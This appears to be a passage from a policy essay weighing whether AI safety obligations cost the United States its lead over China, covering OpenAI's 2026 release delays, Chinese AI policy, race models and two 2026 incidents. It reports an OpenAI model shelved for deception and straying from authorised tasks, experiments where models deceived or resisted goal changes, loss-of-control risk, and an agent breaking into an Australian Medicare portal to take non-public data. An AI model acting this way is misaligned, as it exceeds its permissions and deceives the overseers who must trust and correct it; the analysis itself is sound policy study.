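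On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had "critical" hacking ability. It expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company released Astra on 3 September, after concluding that the model did meet the critical threshold and strengthening its protections.

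That was 27 days after the announcement. The true delay might have been shorter, because OpenAI may not have planned to release the model in early August, or a little longer, if the slowdown began before the company announced it. The wait also varied between users. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got the model first and that OpenAI restricted the model's most powerful hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

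The pause in internal work matters more to the falling-behind argument than the late release, because a company that has to stop some research may also finish its next model late.

In the second delay, reported by Reuters in late September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

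Customers who expected a new model in October therefore waited between a few days and two months. A month is a fair guess but not a clean measurement, because GPT-6.2 was a different model and OpenAI might have released it in November anyway. In that case, the failed test stopped one release but didn't delay the next.

If Chinese models are roughly four to eight months behind, a month's delay is between an eighth and a quarter of the American lead. Testing that delayed only releases would shorten the lead by a month, but only once. If it also delayed work on each successor by a month, a country that released three models a year would lose a quarter of its development time. Premise 2 would then be true, and even people who support the rule should be worried.

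But a law requiring the tests OpenAI ran would have added almost nothing to these delays, since OpenAI ran them without one. The law would slow down a competitor that would otherwise have skipped the tests or released a model despite the same results. It could also slow OpenAI if an official had to repeat the tests, or if it imposed a fixed wait even on models that passed easily.

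## Would a rival exploit another country's restraint?

Premise 3 of the falling-behind argument, that rivals won't accept similar limits, depends on three claims about China: that it is trying to reach the same goal as the United States, that it would speed up if American developers slowed down, and that it would refuse matching limits. David Sacks and many other American officials find the premise obvious, but the three claims are separate. A government could turn away foreign inspectors even if it isn't racing, or let them in while racing because it fears an accident.

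### Is China racing to build superintelligence?

When Americans talk about an AI race, they usually mean a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or outperform people at most mental tasks, and then superintelligence. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge University, argues that this race is mostly American. In the second half of 2025, he and the researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that American companies were racing one another and using "the spectre of Chinese AGI" as their excuse.

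Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's evidence is mostly about what the Chinese government did when it had the chance to race. By the end of 2024, Zhipu and DeepSeek had released models that matched Western ones. Beijing responded with AI+, a programme that pushed factories, hospitals and offices to use AI. They saw no sign of a crash programme to build AGI. Most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close, and thought current methods were a promising step towards it but probably not enough. A resolution on reform that Xi and the Politburo drafted in 2024 treats technology as a way to raise growth and escape foreign chokepoints, and also proposes a system for overseeing AI security.

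Ó hÉigeartaigh also worked on the research behind Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which traces how American technology companies have promoted the idea of a race in advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. In one example, an essay against AI safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". The article is good evidence about why Washington believes in the race, but it can't show what China is doing, since lobbyists' claims are sometimes true.

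In another paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which Amadori and colleagues quote, Ó hÉigeartaigh calls it plausible that AI will eventually let whoever is ahead stay ahead indefinitely. He disputes only that China is now competing for such a lead.

Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, disagrees in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (2025). He starts with the State Council's 2017 AI plan, which listed theories of general AI among its research targets. In 2020 the city of Beijing and two ministries backed a new institute for general AI, and in 2023 the city introduced measures on shared computing power, open training data and "exploring new paths toward AGI". Anhui and Inner Mongolia held competitions, and in April 2025 Shanghai launched a programme that divided AGI into subfields. That month Xi told the Politburo to "seize the decisive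 opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. The AI+ plan that August set milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035.

Johnson's best point is that a government can want both adoption and frontier research, because adoption brings in money and political support and research reduces dependence on other countries. If he is right, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke can't use China's AI+ policy as evidence that it isn't pursuing AGI.

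But much of Johnson's case depends on translation. The Chinese term 通用人工智能 can mean AGI in the American sense or just general-purpose AI, which would include an ordinary chatbot. He gives two translations of Xi's eight characters (占领先机、赢得优势), and one of them adds the word "decisive", which has no equivalent in the Chinese. Where the central texts he cites don't mention AGI, he infers it, for instance by calling Xi's 2025 remarks a "tacit endorsement". Oddly, he leaves out the April 2023 Politburo meeting, where the leadership did use the term.

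### What speeches, plans and budgets can show

Speeches show what leaders want officials and foreigners to hear. In calling on China to win the advantage, Xi told Chinese officials that AI matters, but he could have said the same about electric cars. Such phrases are weak evidence that a leader is pursuing a particular goal, such as superintelligence.

Local plans are better evidence of where money goes, though local officials have their own reasons for writing them. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) collects reports from the July 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai. In it, Alvin Wang Graylin writes that Beijing judges regional leaders on jobs, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation and social stability. A governor who wants subsidies and start-ups therefore has a reason to put a fashionable term in the title of his plan. The Anhui and Inner Mongolia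 competitions were both for *applications* of general AI, which suggests that the provinces mostly wanted new businesses.

Company statements show ambition more directly. Johnson quotes Alibaba's chief executive, who said in 2025 that AGI was a certainty and that superintelligence was the ultimate goal. Chinese and American executives both say such things to impress investors. Graylin found that people at Chinese labs generally understood AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work", and saw it as one long-term aim among several. But he also reports that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned and is choosing its research with AGI in mind. Both developments, which were not known when Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote, make it harder to distinguish company ambition from state policy.

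Spending should be the best evidence of China's ambition, because it is expensive to fake. But the comparison with the Manhattan Project is misleading, because the American government has no such project either. American companies pay for the race themselves, and five of them planned to spend more than $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to The Next Web (2026). China spends much less, but it also can't buy enough advanced chips, so its low spending doesn't prove that its ambition is low.

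China has companies trying to build AGI, and its government helps them, largely for industrial reasons. There isn't good evidence that its leaders have organised a national sprint to superintelligence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, likewise think that China "does not yet appear bent on racing".

Whether a rival would exploit another country's restraint matters a great deal to someone who wants to drop safety rules because they believe the first country to build superintelligence will rule the world. It matters less to a minister worried about hospitals and power stations. That worry only requires Chinese models to keep getting better at hacking, which is not in dispute.

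### Would China speed up if America slowed down?

A shortage of advanced chips limits how fast Chinese developers can work, and an American slowdown wouldn't give them more chips. It might even slow them down, since they would have fewer new American models to copy. The more realistic danger is that they would continue at the same pace. If American developers stopped all work on new models for three months and Chinese developers didn't, a six-month lag would shrink to about three months.

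China's chip purchases roughly indicate how urgently Beijing is pursuing AI. In November 2026 Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, described a "paucity of orders" from China for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip it could buy with a licence, because the Chinese were trying to build their own. He thought those chips were probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A government that cared only about speed would presumably buy every H200 it could get. But Graylin reports that Chinese labs still train their frontier models largely on better Nvidia hardware, which they use through partners abroad, so they may not need the H200 much.

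Theories of Chinese politics conflict on this question. If Singer and Sheehan are right that Chinese leaders regulate more when they feel they have caught up, an American slowdown that narrowed the gap would make Beijing more willing to regulate. But a government that sees a chance to overtake its rival might instead want to take it. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) raised this doubt in July, after more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had asked the American government to help "pace" the industry. Chinese models had nearly caught up with American ones by then, so China was unlikely to stop.

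Nobody has tested either prediction, because no American government has slowed its developers down enough for China to react.

The history of biological weapons offers a partial precedent for the view that a rival would exploit restraint. In 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American programme to develop them, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The Soviets signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972, but it had no inspections, and they secretly expanded their own programme, which Boris Yeltsin admitted twenty years later. They did exploit American restraint on a large scale, but it is harder to say that stopping made the United States less secure, since it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and its own biological weapons wouldn't have protected anyone from Soviet ones. Giving up a frontier AI model could weaken a country's security more, because defenders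 use the same models as attackers.

### Would China accept matching limits?

China has already accepted some limits without asking America to match them. Sheehan (2026), in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, points out that Beijing regulated AI before Chinese AI companies began their rapid rise. The Communist Party would want most of those rules whatever America did, but the rules still contradict the simple version of premise 3, in which no government would burden its own developers during a race.

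A slowdown is a much bigger request than a registration rule. In 2026 Anthropic suggested a pause on the condition that well-resourced frontier labs in several countries all stopped together and others could verify that they had. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai fairly explains the reasoning, which is that a lab that stopped alone would fall behind without making the world much safer, so both the United States and China would have to take part. It then discusses the proposal as long-term positioning by Anthropic, part of a safety "narrative" the company began building early. Trump's allies made much the same accusation when American executives called for a slowdown that September.

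The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, quotes Anthropic as wanting a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" as soon as possible. It also points out that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has begun a formal pause, and that others may not take the idea seriously until governments do.

Visitors to the Shanghai conference came back with different impressions of how seriously China takes safety. Graylin found that leading labs mostly treat safety as a government requirement and already find the existing rules a burden. The labs gave little priority to preventing loss of control of AI, though Xi mentioned the risk in his opening speech. Regulators still cared most about forbidden content. Graylin concludes that Beijing is unlikely to support proposals to prevent loss of control, and that joint work to stop criminals and terrorists from using AI for cyberattacks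 or chemical and biological weapons has a better chance.

Paul Triolo, who attended the same conference, was more impressed. He describes a growing network of Chinese organisations that can evaluate frontier models, above all the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which understands how large models work because it trains them. He thinks China has decided that frontier AI needs dedicated safety institutions. But he found little public evidence that the laboratory can demand access to a model from Alibaba or DeepSeek before release, or that a bad result would stop the release. Graylin and Triolo may both be right, since labs can find safety rules tedious while researchers elsewhere get better at testing. Graylin's account matters more for premise 3, because the labs are the ones that would have to slow down.

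Several of Graylin's contacts told him, without prompting, that they would support an international standard for safety evaluations, similar to what the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear power. They also doubted that the United States would honor any agreement.

### How the argument can make itself true

Those doubts are reasonable, given how quickly Trump revoked Biden's order. A Chinese official arguing that rivals won't accept limits could cite the United States as evidence.

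The Chinese and American governments have cited each other's ambition for years. In its 2017 AI plan, China's State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and said that the leading developed countries were building national security strategies around it. Xi called AI "a key strategic lever" for taking the initiative in global competition in 2018. In 2021 the American commission chaired by Eric Schmidt cited "China's ambition to surpass the United States" to justify its recommendations. By 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China wanted a programme like the Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. In April 2025 Xi spoke of winning the advantage, and Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in September 2026.

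Scholars of international relations call this kind of spiral a security dilemma. One state acts to make itself safer, its rival can't be sure the action is defensive and responds in kind, and both end up less safe. The chip controls are an example. Loke writes that after the US sanctioned the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018, Xi told scientists that core technologies could not be "obtained, bought, or begged for", and China began to build more of its own. Washington saw this as an adversary trying to free itself from American pressure, and tightened the controls again.

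Rendall and colleagues explain that AI makes the problem worse because officials can't count AI capability the way they count missiles, and tests of it are often wrong. Two governments can therefore look at the same evidence and each conclude that it is behind, or that it would win a war. Each may also fear that a sudden jump in the other's AI will make its own nuclear weapons useless. Even if that fear is baseless, it could make leaders quicker to strike in a crisis.

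Some American plans would frighten Chinese leaders. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by Amadori and colleagues, proposed offering China a deal once it was clear that the United States would "decisively win". If Chinese leaders believe that a country can win permanently, such a plan gives them a strong reason to race or to sabotage American projects before then.

Unlike most security measures, a safety obligation rarely threatens anyone. If Congress required developers to test models for dangerous abilities, China would have no obvious reason to feel less safe. One exception is the early-access scheme in Trump's June 2026 order, because the head of an electronic spying agency picks the models it covers. The scheme may well help American banks, but Beijing probably sees it as a way for an enemy spy agency to get the best hacking tools first.

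The spiral explanation is also limited because it assumes that both governments mainly want to be safe. If one wants dominance for its own sake, reassurance won't calm it. Outsiders can't easily tell a frightened rival from an ambitious one, because both build data centres.

### The case for distrust

China's position gives it good reasons to encourage restraint in other countries. A country that is six months behind gains from almost any American pause it doesn't have to join. It could also readily agree to a fixed ceiling on model capability, since the Americans would reach the ceiling first and have to wait while it caught up. Leaders have the opposite bias, so an agreement to freeze every country at its current level would suit Washington, and Beijing would be right to be suspicious of it.

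In May 2026 Anthropic published a paper describing two possible futures for 2028, one in which the United States has a commanding lead and one in which China has kept up, which the paper associates with "authoritarian AI leadership". Anthropic wanted stronger efforts to keep restricted chips out of Chinese labs. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from the ChinAI newsletter, accuses the company of treating its beliefs about this competition as doctrine and ignoring contrary evidence. That may be fair, but someone much less certain than Anthropic about China might still not want to rely on China's word.

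Officials can easily make statements in favor of restraint. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American group that wants an international halt to superintelligence, collects encouraging statements by Chinese officials. In 2023, for instance, China's ambassador told the UN Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". None of the officials it quotes offered to stop a particular Chinese model. People who hope for an agreement chose the statements, and a hawk could compile three pages of Xi's remarks about winning.

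Chinese labs told Graylin that if Washington really cared about safety, it would let them have more computing power, because labs that are short of it cut corners on testing. That may be true, but they would also say it if they only wanted the chips. Graylin himself presents the sceptics' case that each Chinese offer commits Beijing to little and would require a lot from Washington, such as taking companies off export blacklists in return for goodwill. He thinks the sceptics are right about China's motives but wrong about the consequences, because a small, reversible deal could still create a way to check what the other side is doing.

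How hard it is to check whether a country is keeping a promise depends on what it promised. When a Chinese company lets anyone download a model, foreign testers can examine it, as British and American officials did with Kimi K3. They could see whether it refused to help with an attack, and complain if it didn't. A promise not to *train* a model is much harder to verify. Inspectors would have to find the chips, some of which are outside China. Moonshot has allegedly used advanced Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, according to Triolo. Inspectors would then have to work out what the chips were doing, probably with less cooperation than METR got from Anthropic.

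The hawks' objection that a rival would exploit restraint is strong against a pause in development but fairly weak against matching rules on testing and release. Hawks usually make the falling-behind argument against such rules, not against a pause.

Graylin's preferred precedent is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the American and Soviet navies agreed on how their ships should behave near each other. Neither side had to trust the other, because each captain could see whether the other ship kept its distance. But the agreement didn't limit how many ships either side could build, and there is little reason to expect an AI version to slow AI development.

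### What the presidents' dialogue has produced

American and Chinese officials had talked about AI before 2026. The Biden administration held one round of official talks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons. Tsinghua University's CISS, a security research centre, has also held 14 rounds of unofficial talks with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, since 2019.

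When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to open a dialogue on AI between their governments, though this was a small part of the summit. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu (2026) found that the two governments described even their main agreement differently, with Washington promoting deals and Beijing promoting a doctrine. Trump said on his way home that he and Xi had discussed guardrails for AI, which The Next Web interpreted as a signal about procedure more than a policy.

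China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September, during their eighth round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi visited Washington later that month, and the two governments announced a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and promised more talks. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical, except that the Americans call the subject "Super Intelligence" and promised the next exchange "by November", while the Chinese promised it "in November". Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (2026) notes that the visit ended without a formal agreement on AI.

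The incident channel could be useful even if neither country trusts the other. If an American model escaped and attacked a Chinese bank, Beijing might assume that Washington had ordered the attack. A quick warning could prevent a dangerous mistake. But in mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

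In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that he expected the United States and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would be the closest the two countries have come to discussing matching limits. On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

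Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen three days later. Afterwards Bessent announced their agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that neither country should launch a major operation without human involvement. He added that American labs still had to keep their lead, as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader agreement on minimum guardrails, but doesn't explain what they are. At the end of the month, Udinmwen wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the military promise would work.

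The promise on military AI goes further than the one Biden and Xi made about nuclear weapons, if Bessent described it accurately. It requires little sacrifice, because few generals want to hand a major attack over to a machine, and it would be very hard to verify. It places no obligations on companies. Neither government seems to have announced a separate November session of the dialogue or said whether officials exchanged testing methods in Shenzhen. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

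## Does extra speed add more security than it costs?

Premise 4 of the falling-behind argument is that a country loses more security by falling behind than it gains from the safety obligations that cause the lag. This premise can be false even if the other three are true.

### Putting numbers on the 60-day law

Nobody has measured both sides of this comparison, so all the numbers here are invented. Suppose a new frontier model has a 3 percent chance of causing a disaster, such as a blackout lasting weeks, and the hypothetical law's 60 days of testing cut that chance to 1 percent. If the disaster would reduce the country's security by 100 units, the law prevents a loss of 2 units on average. Now suppose each month of lost lead reduces security by 0.5 units. The law shortens the lead by about two months, which is a loss of 1 unit, so the country is 1 unit better off keeping the law.

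The answer flips if a month of lead is worth more than 1 unit. The cost vanishes if the rival makes its own developers test for as long, because the lead then stays the same. Other assumptions matter too:

| What changes | Units saved | Units lost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 1 | Keep the law |
| A month of lead is worth 1.5 units | 2 | 3 | Loosen it |
| The rival tests for as long | 2 | 0 | Keep it |
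| Testing cuts the risk only to 2.5% | 0.5 | 1 | Loosen it |
| The developer would have done half the testing anyway, for half the benefit | 1 | 0.5 | Keep it |

A law can pass this test as a whole and still require too much testing. Suppose the first 30 days of testing cut the risk from 3 percent to 1.2 percent, and the next 30 only from 1.2 percent to 1 percent. The second month then gains 0.2 units of security but loses 0.5, so the government should halve the testing period. This is the modest form of the falling-behind argument, and it is correct with these numbers.

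The doctrine Abiri attacks, that an extra month of lead outweighs any possible reduction in risk, would hold only with much more extreme numbers. A perfect safeguard would save 3 units here, so a month of lead would have to be worth more than that.

A hawk and a supporter of the law could agree on all this arithmetic and still disagree about how much danger the tests remove, how bad the disaster would be, how much the law shortens the lead, and what a month of lead is worth. OpenAI's delays in 2026 give a rough idea of how long serious testing takes. The other quantities are mostly guesses, and the value of a month of lead is the hardest to estimate.

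### A race in which everyone cuts corners

The example treats the rival's behaviour as fixed, but in a race each side's caution may depend on the other's. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of this for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI:

1. Each team has a random level of capability, *c*, anywhere between 0 and a maximum, *µ*.
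2. It chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first.
4. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference.

When *µ* is large, differences in capability decide the race and a team gains little by cutting corners. The model also includes enmity, *e*, which runs from 0 to 1. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, so it doesn't care who wins when *e* is 0 and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

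Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth about AI research at the time, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, so it gains *εse*/*µ*. But with *n* equally cautious teams it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of *ε*, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = *µ*/(*en*). The chance of disaster is therefore:

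1 − *µ*/(*en*)

This holds when *µ* is less than *en*. Above that, every team chooses complete safety and the risk is zero.

Two other cases give different formulas. When each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams gamble, and the risk is 1 − *nµ*/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)) for small values of *µ*. When every team knows every capability, the leader takes only as much care as its lead over the second team allows, and the risk is 1 − *µ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)) if *µ* is smaller than *e*. Putting some values into the formulas, including the versions for larger *µ*, gives these chances of disaster:

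| Teams | Enmity | *µ* | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More enmity between teams never makes the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, adding teams makes the winner less likely to be a weak team that took big risks.

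The researchers were surprised to find that having no information is always safest. If the model is right, a well-publicised estimate that China is only four months behind could make both countries more reckless. But at lower enmity, full information can be safer than private information, as in the third row, because a team that knows it is well ahead can be more careful.

When no team knows its own capability or its rivals', every team skips the same precautions. This raises the risk of disaster but leaves each team with the same chance of winning as if all had taken full precautions. A safety rule that bound all of them would therefore not reduce any team's chance of winning.

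Armstrong and colleagues don't consider a law that binds only one team, but we can work out its effect from their assumptions. With two teams, maximum enmity, no information and *µ* = 1, each team has a 25 percent chance of winning safely if there is no law. If a law makes one team take full precautions and its rival carries on as before, the law-abiding team's chance of winning safely falls to 12.5 percent, and the risk of disaster is 44 percent. But the rival no longer needs to take as much risk, and its best response is to raise its own safety from 0.5 to about 0.82. The risk of disaster then drops to about 12 percent, and the law-abiding team's chance of winning safely rises to 33 percent, which is higher than it was without the law.

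So in this model, a country can gain from restraining itself, even against a bitter enemy, provided the enemy notices and eases off, but nobody has tested whether China would respond that way.

The model leaves out a lot. It assumes a single race with one winner, but real developers release several AI systems a year, and a second-rate system can also do damage. It also assumes that every precaution slows development. And because it caps enmity at 1, it excludes anyone who thinks a rival's victory would be worse than a disaster, a view some American hawks hold.

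A later paper, *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), models two states that can deploy a dangerous technology early or wait until they understand it better. A laggard that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, avoids the risk unless it catches up. A very hostile laggard that is fairly close behind takes the risk, and in that case both states are safer if it catches up.

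This makes the safety value of a longer lead uncertain. Extra speed might discourage the rival from taking risks, or leave it desperate and still close enough to take them. Stafford and his colleagues also found that safety improvements can lose some or all of their benefit, because a state may respond by deploying a technology it had considered too dangerous. A legal limit on how much risk a developer may take would guard against this better than research that only makes a given technology safer.

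Abiri cites another model, by Chan, Papyshev and Yarime, in which strict regulation becomes the best policy when foreign competition is strong. That model measures consumer welfare, so it is more relevant to the argument about growth than to the one about security. All these models only work out what follows from their assumptions and are not evidence of what Washington or Beijing would do.

### Abiri's three time horizons

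Abiri rejects premise 4. He argues that loosening safety obligations harms security over the next year, the next three years and beyond, a division he takes from Dario Amodei's July 2023 Senate testimony. His evidence is thinner for the later periods.

In the near term, Abiri worries mostly about propaganda, but also about hacking. Some of this harm has already happened. In May 2023, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly pushed down share prices. During the 2024 American election, researchers found 154 widely debunked fakes still online without labels. He wants labels that record where a picture or video came from, more openness about how platforms choose what to show people, and liability for companies that ignore foreseeable harm.

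Abiri has less evidence that these rules would work against a foreign state. He reports that labels can help software detect fakes with more than 95 percent accuracy, but that figure comes from OpenAI and is for a tool that recognises pictures from OpenAI's own image generator. A Russian intelligence officer can use a downloadable model that adds no label. Many of Abiri's remedies also apply to social media platforms, so a government could drop a testing law for frontier models without affecting those remedies.

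In the medium term he is mainly concerned with biological weapons. He quotes a report in which RAND, an American research organisation, says that language models "lower the educational and knowledge barriers" by supplying protocols and helping to fix problems. This is evidence about knowledge, but it is a forecast that many more people will therefore be able to build a weapon, because they would also need materials, equipment and practical skill. Amodei told the Senate that AI could greatly widen the range of people able to carry out a biological attack within two or three years, a period that ended in July 2026. He was predicting what people would be able to do, so checking his prediction would take careful tests, and a lack of attacks wouldn't prove him wrong.

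If the forecast is right, this is Abiri's strongest case against premise 4. Being six months ahead of China gives little protection against a terrorist with a downloaded model that nobody can recall. Better models might help scientists develop vaccines faster, which counts in favour of speed, but the vaccine would still come after the attack.

The long-term case is about AGI that nobody can control. The evidence comes from experiments in which existing models deceived people, exploited loopholes or tried to avoid changes to their goals. Abiri predicts that much more capable systems would behave the same way when running cyber defences or nuclear deterrence, and that no one could switch them off. He draws heavily on *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which China steals an American model and both countries abandon caution. The scenario illustrates how a race might go wrong but isn't evidence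 of how likely that is.

Abiri says precautionary regulation "threatens few downsides" if AGI never arrives. That assumes regulation does little harm, which his opponents deny when they assert premise 2. For all three periods, he makes a good case that some safety obligations provide security. He doesn't weigh that security against the harm a particular delay would do, so he hasn't shown that every obligation is worth keeping.

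### Losing the race, starting a war or losing control

Rendall and colleagues argue that speed can itself make a country less secure. In their view, a country that races to build superintelligence runs three risks: a rival may overtake it, the race may start a war, and the AI may escape everyone's control.

The first risk, losing the race, is easy to forget when one's own country is ahead. Only one country can win, and an American sprint might provoke a Chinese one. The United States could then spend the money, take the risks and end up with a smaller lead than before.

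War is a risk because states have sometimes attacked a rival to stop it gaining a decisive advantage. The three authors give good reasons to doubt that AI would lead to such an attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, a cyberattack might not destroy a rival's AI programme, and neither nuclear power would lightly bomb the other's data centres. But they also note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that many of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, which the United States and China might fight over anyway. They think an attack would be most likely if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself.

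Supporters of dominance can cite an older theory, by the political scientist A.F.K. Organski, that a large imbalance of power keeps the peace because the stronger side doesn't need to fight and the weaker side would be foolish to. This theory is compatible with the fear of preventive war. America might be safe once it was dominant, but China would have the strongest reason to attack just before that.

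The third risk, losing control of the system itself, separates AI from earlier arms races. Developers can build a powerful system faster if they don't worry about controlling it, so a race takes time and money away from safety. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. This is only opinion, and such systems might seek power without getting much of it. Rendall and colleagues also quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang, who warn that officials might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative was falling behind. Schmidt also takes the danger of a lag seriously, having chaired the 2021 American commission.

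In the invented example, the danger of war reduces the value of a month's lead, perhaps to below zero if extra speed frightens a rival into attacking. A greater danger of losing control raises the risk of disaster above 3 percent. But these dangers come from a race to superintelligence, so they are a weak reason to delay an ordinary new model unless one thinks superintelligence is only a few models away.

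Some supporters of speed object that safety discoveries spread to rivals, so a country that pays for them helps its competitors without getting ahead. Abiri replies that early rules on nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and biotechnology gave lasting advantages to the countries that followed them and held back those that didn't. This claim is hard to reconcile with the secret Soviet biological weapons programme. Rendall and colleagues argue more convincingly that no country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a rogue Soviet missile would have endangered the United States too. Sharing safety research of this kind adds security without requiring anyone to slow down.

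### Two break-ins in 2026

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while researching the country's medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from emails and messages that a minister gave to parliament. The agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health body. It then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards on its public models.

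OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs, but it didn't tell the agency responsible, Services Australia, until 10 September, 83 days after the event. It emailed an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found the message almost 36 hours later. For nearly three months, a hostile government could have used the same flaw, which let anyone give the server instructions without a password. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised OpenAI's response.

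The known damage was small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and Albanese said the government didn't believe the agent had reached personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). There is also no sign that OpenAI left the safeguards off because it was racing China. The 60-day law wouldn't have prevented the break-in, because it doesn't restrict internal use.

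A duty to report incidents would have been more useful. If a 15-day deadline like California's had covered this kind of break-in and started on 12 August, Services Australia would have heard about it two weeks sooner. Sending that email earlier would not have reduced the United States' lead.

The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October did much more harm. American investigators blamed a North Korean hacking group called TraderTraitor (Greig 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*), but North Korea denies it.

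*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's account. In June an engineer downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance noticed and replaced his computer, but the attackers had already learned who he worked with. In September they approached another engineer who was looking for work and interviewed him several times for a job at a fake company. The coding test they sent him contained malware. On 20 October they used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the systems of two developers who worked on the exchange's wallets. Nine days later they began emptying the wallets, and took more than 233 million units of one currency in four minutes.

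If the investigators are right, a hostile state stole billions partly by using a company's own AI tool against it. A country that adopts AI quickly without controlling what its AI tools can access may give its enemies new ways to attack it. The falling-behind argument leaves out this risk because its premise is that faster adoption improves security.

But the theft doesn't show that the attackers had better AI than the defenders, or even that they needed AI. They got in through a fake job offer and used stolen credentials for the final step. According to Radar Digital's *Binance* (2026), the tracing firm Elliptic found no evidence that AI agents made any decisions as the thieves moved the money. A law on testing frontier models probably wouldn't have helped, since the weakness was in how one company connected a tool to its own systems. A longer American lead over China wouldn't have helped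 much either.

### The best case for speed

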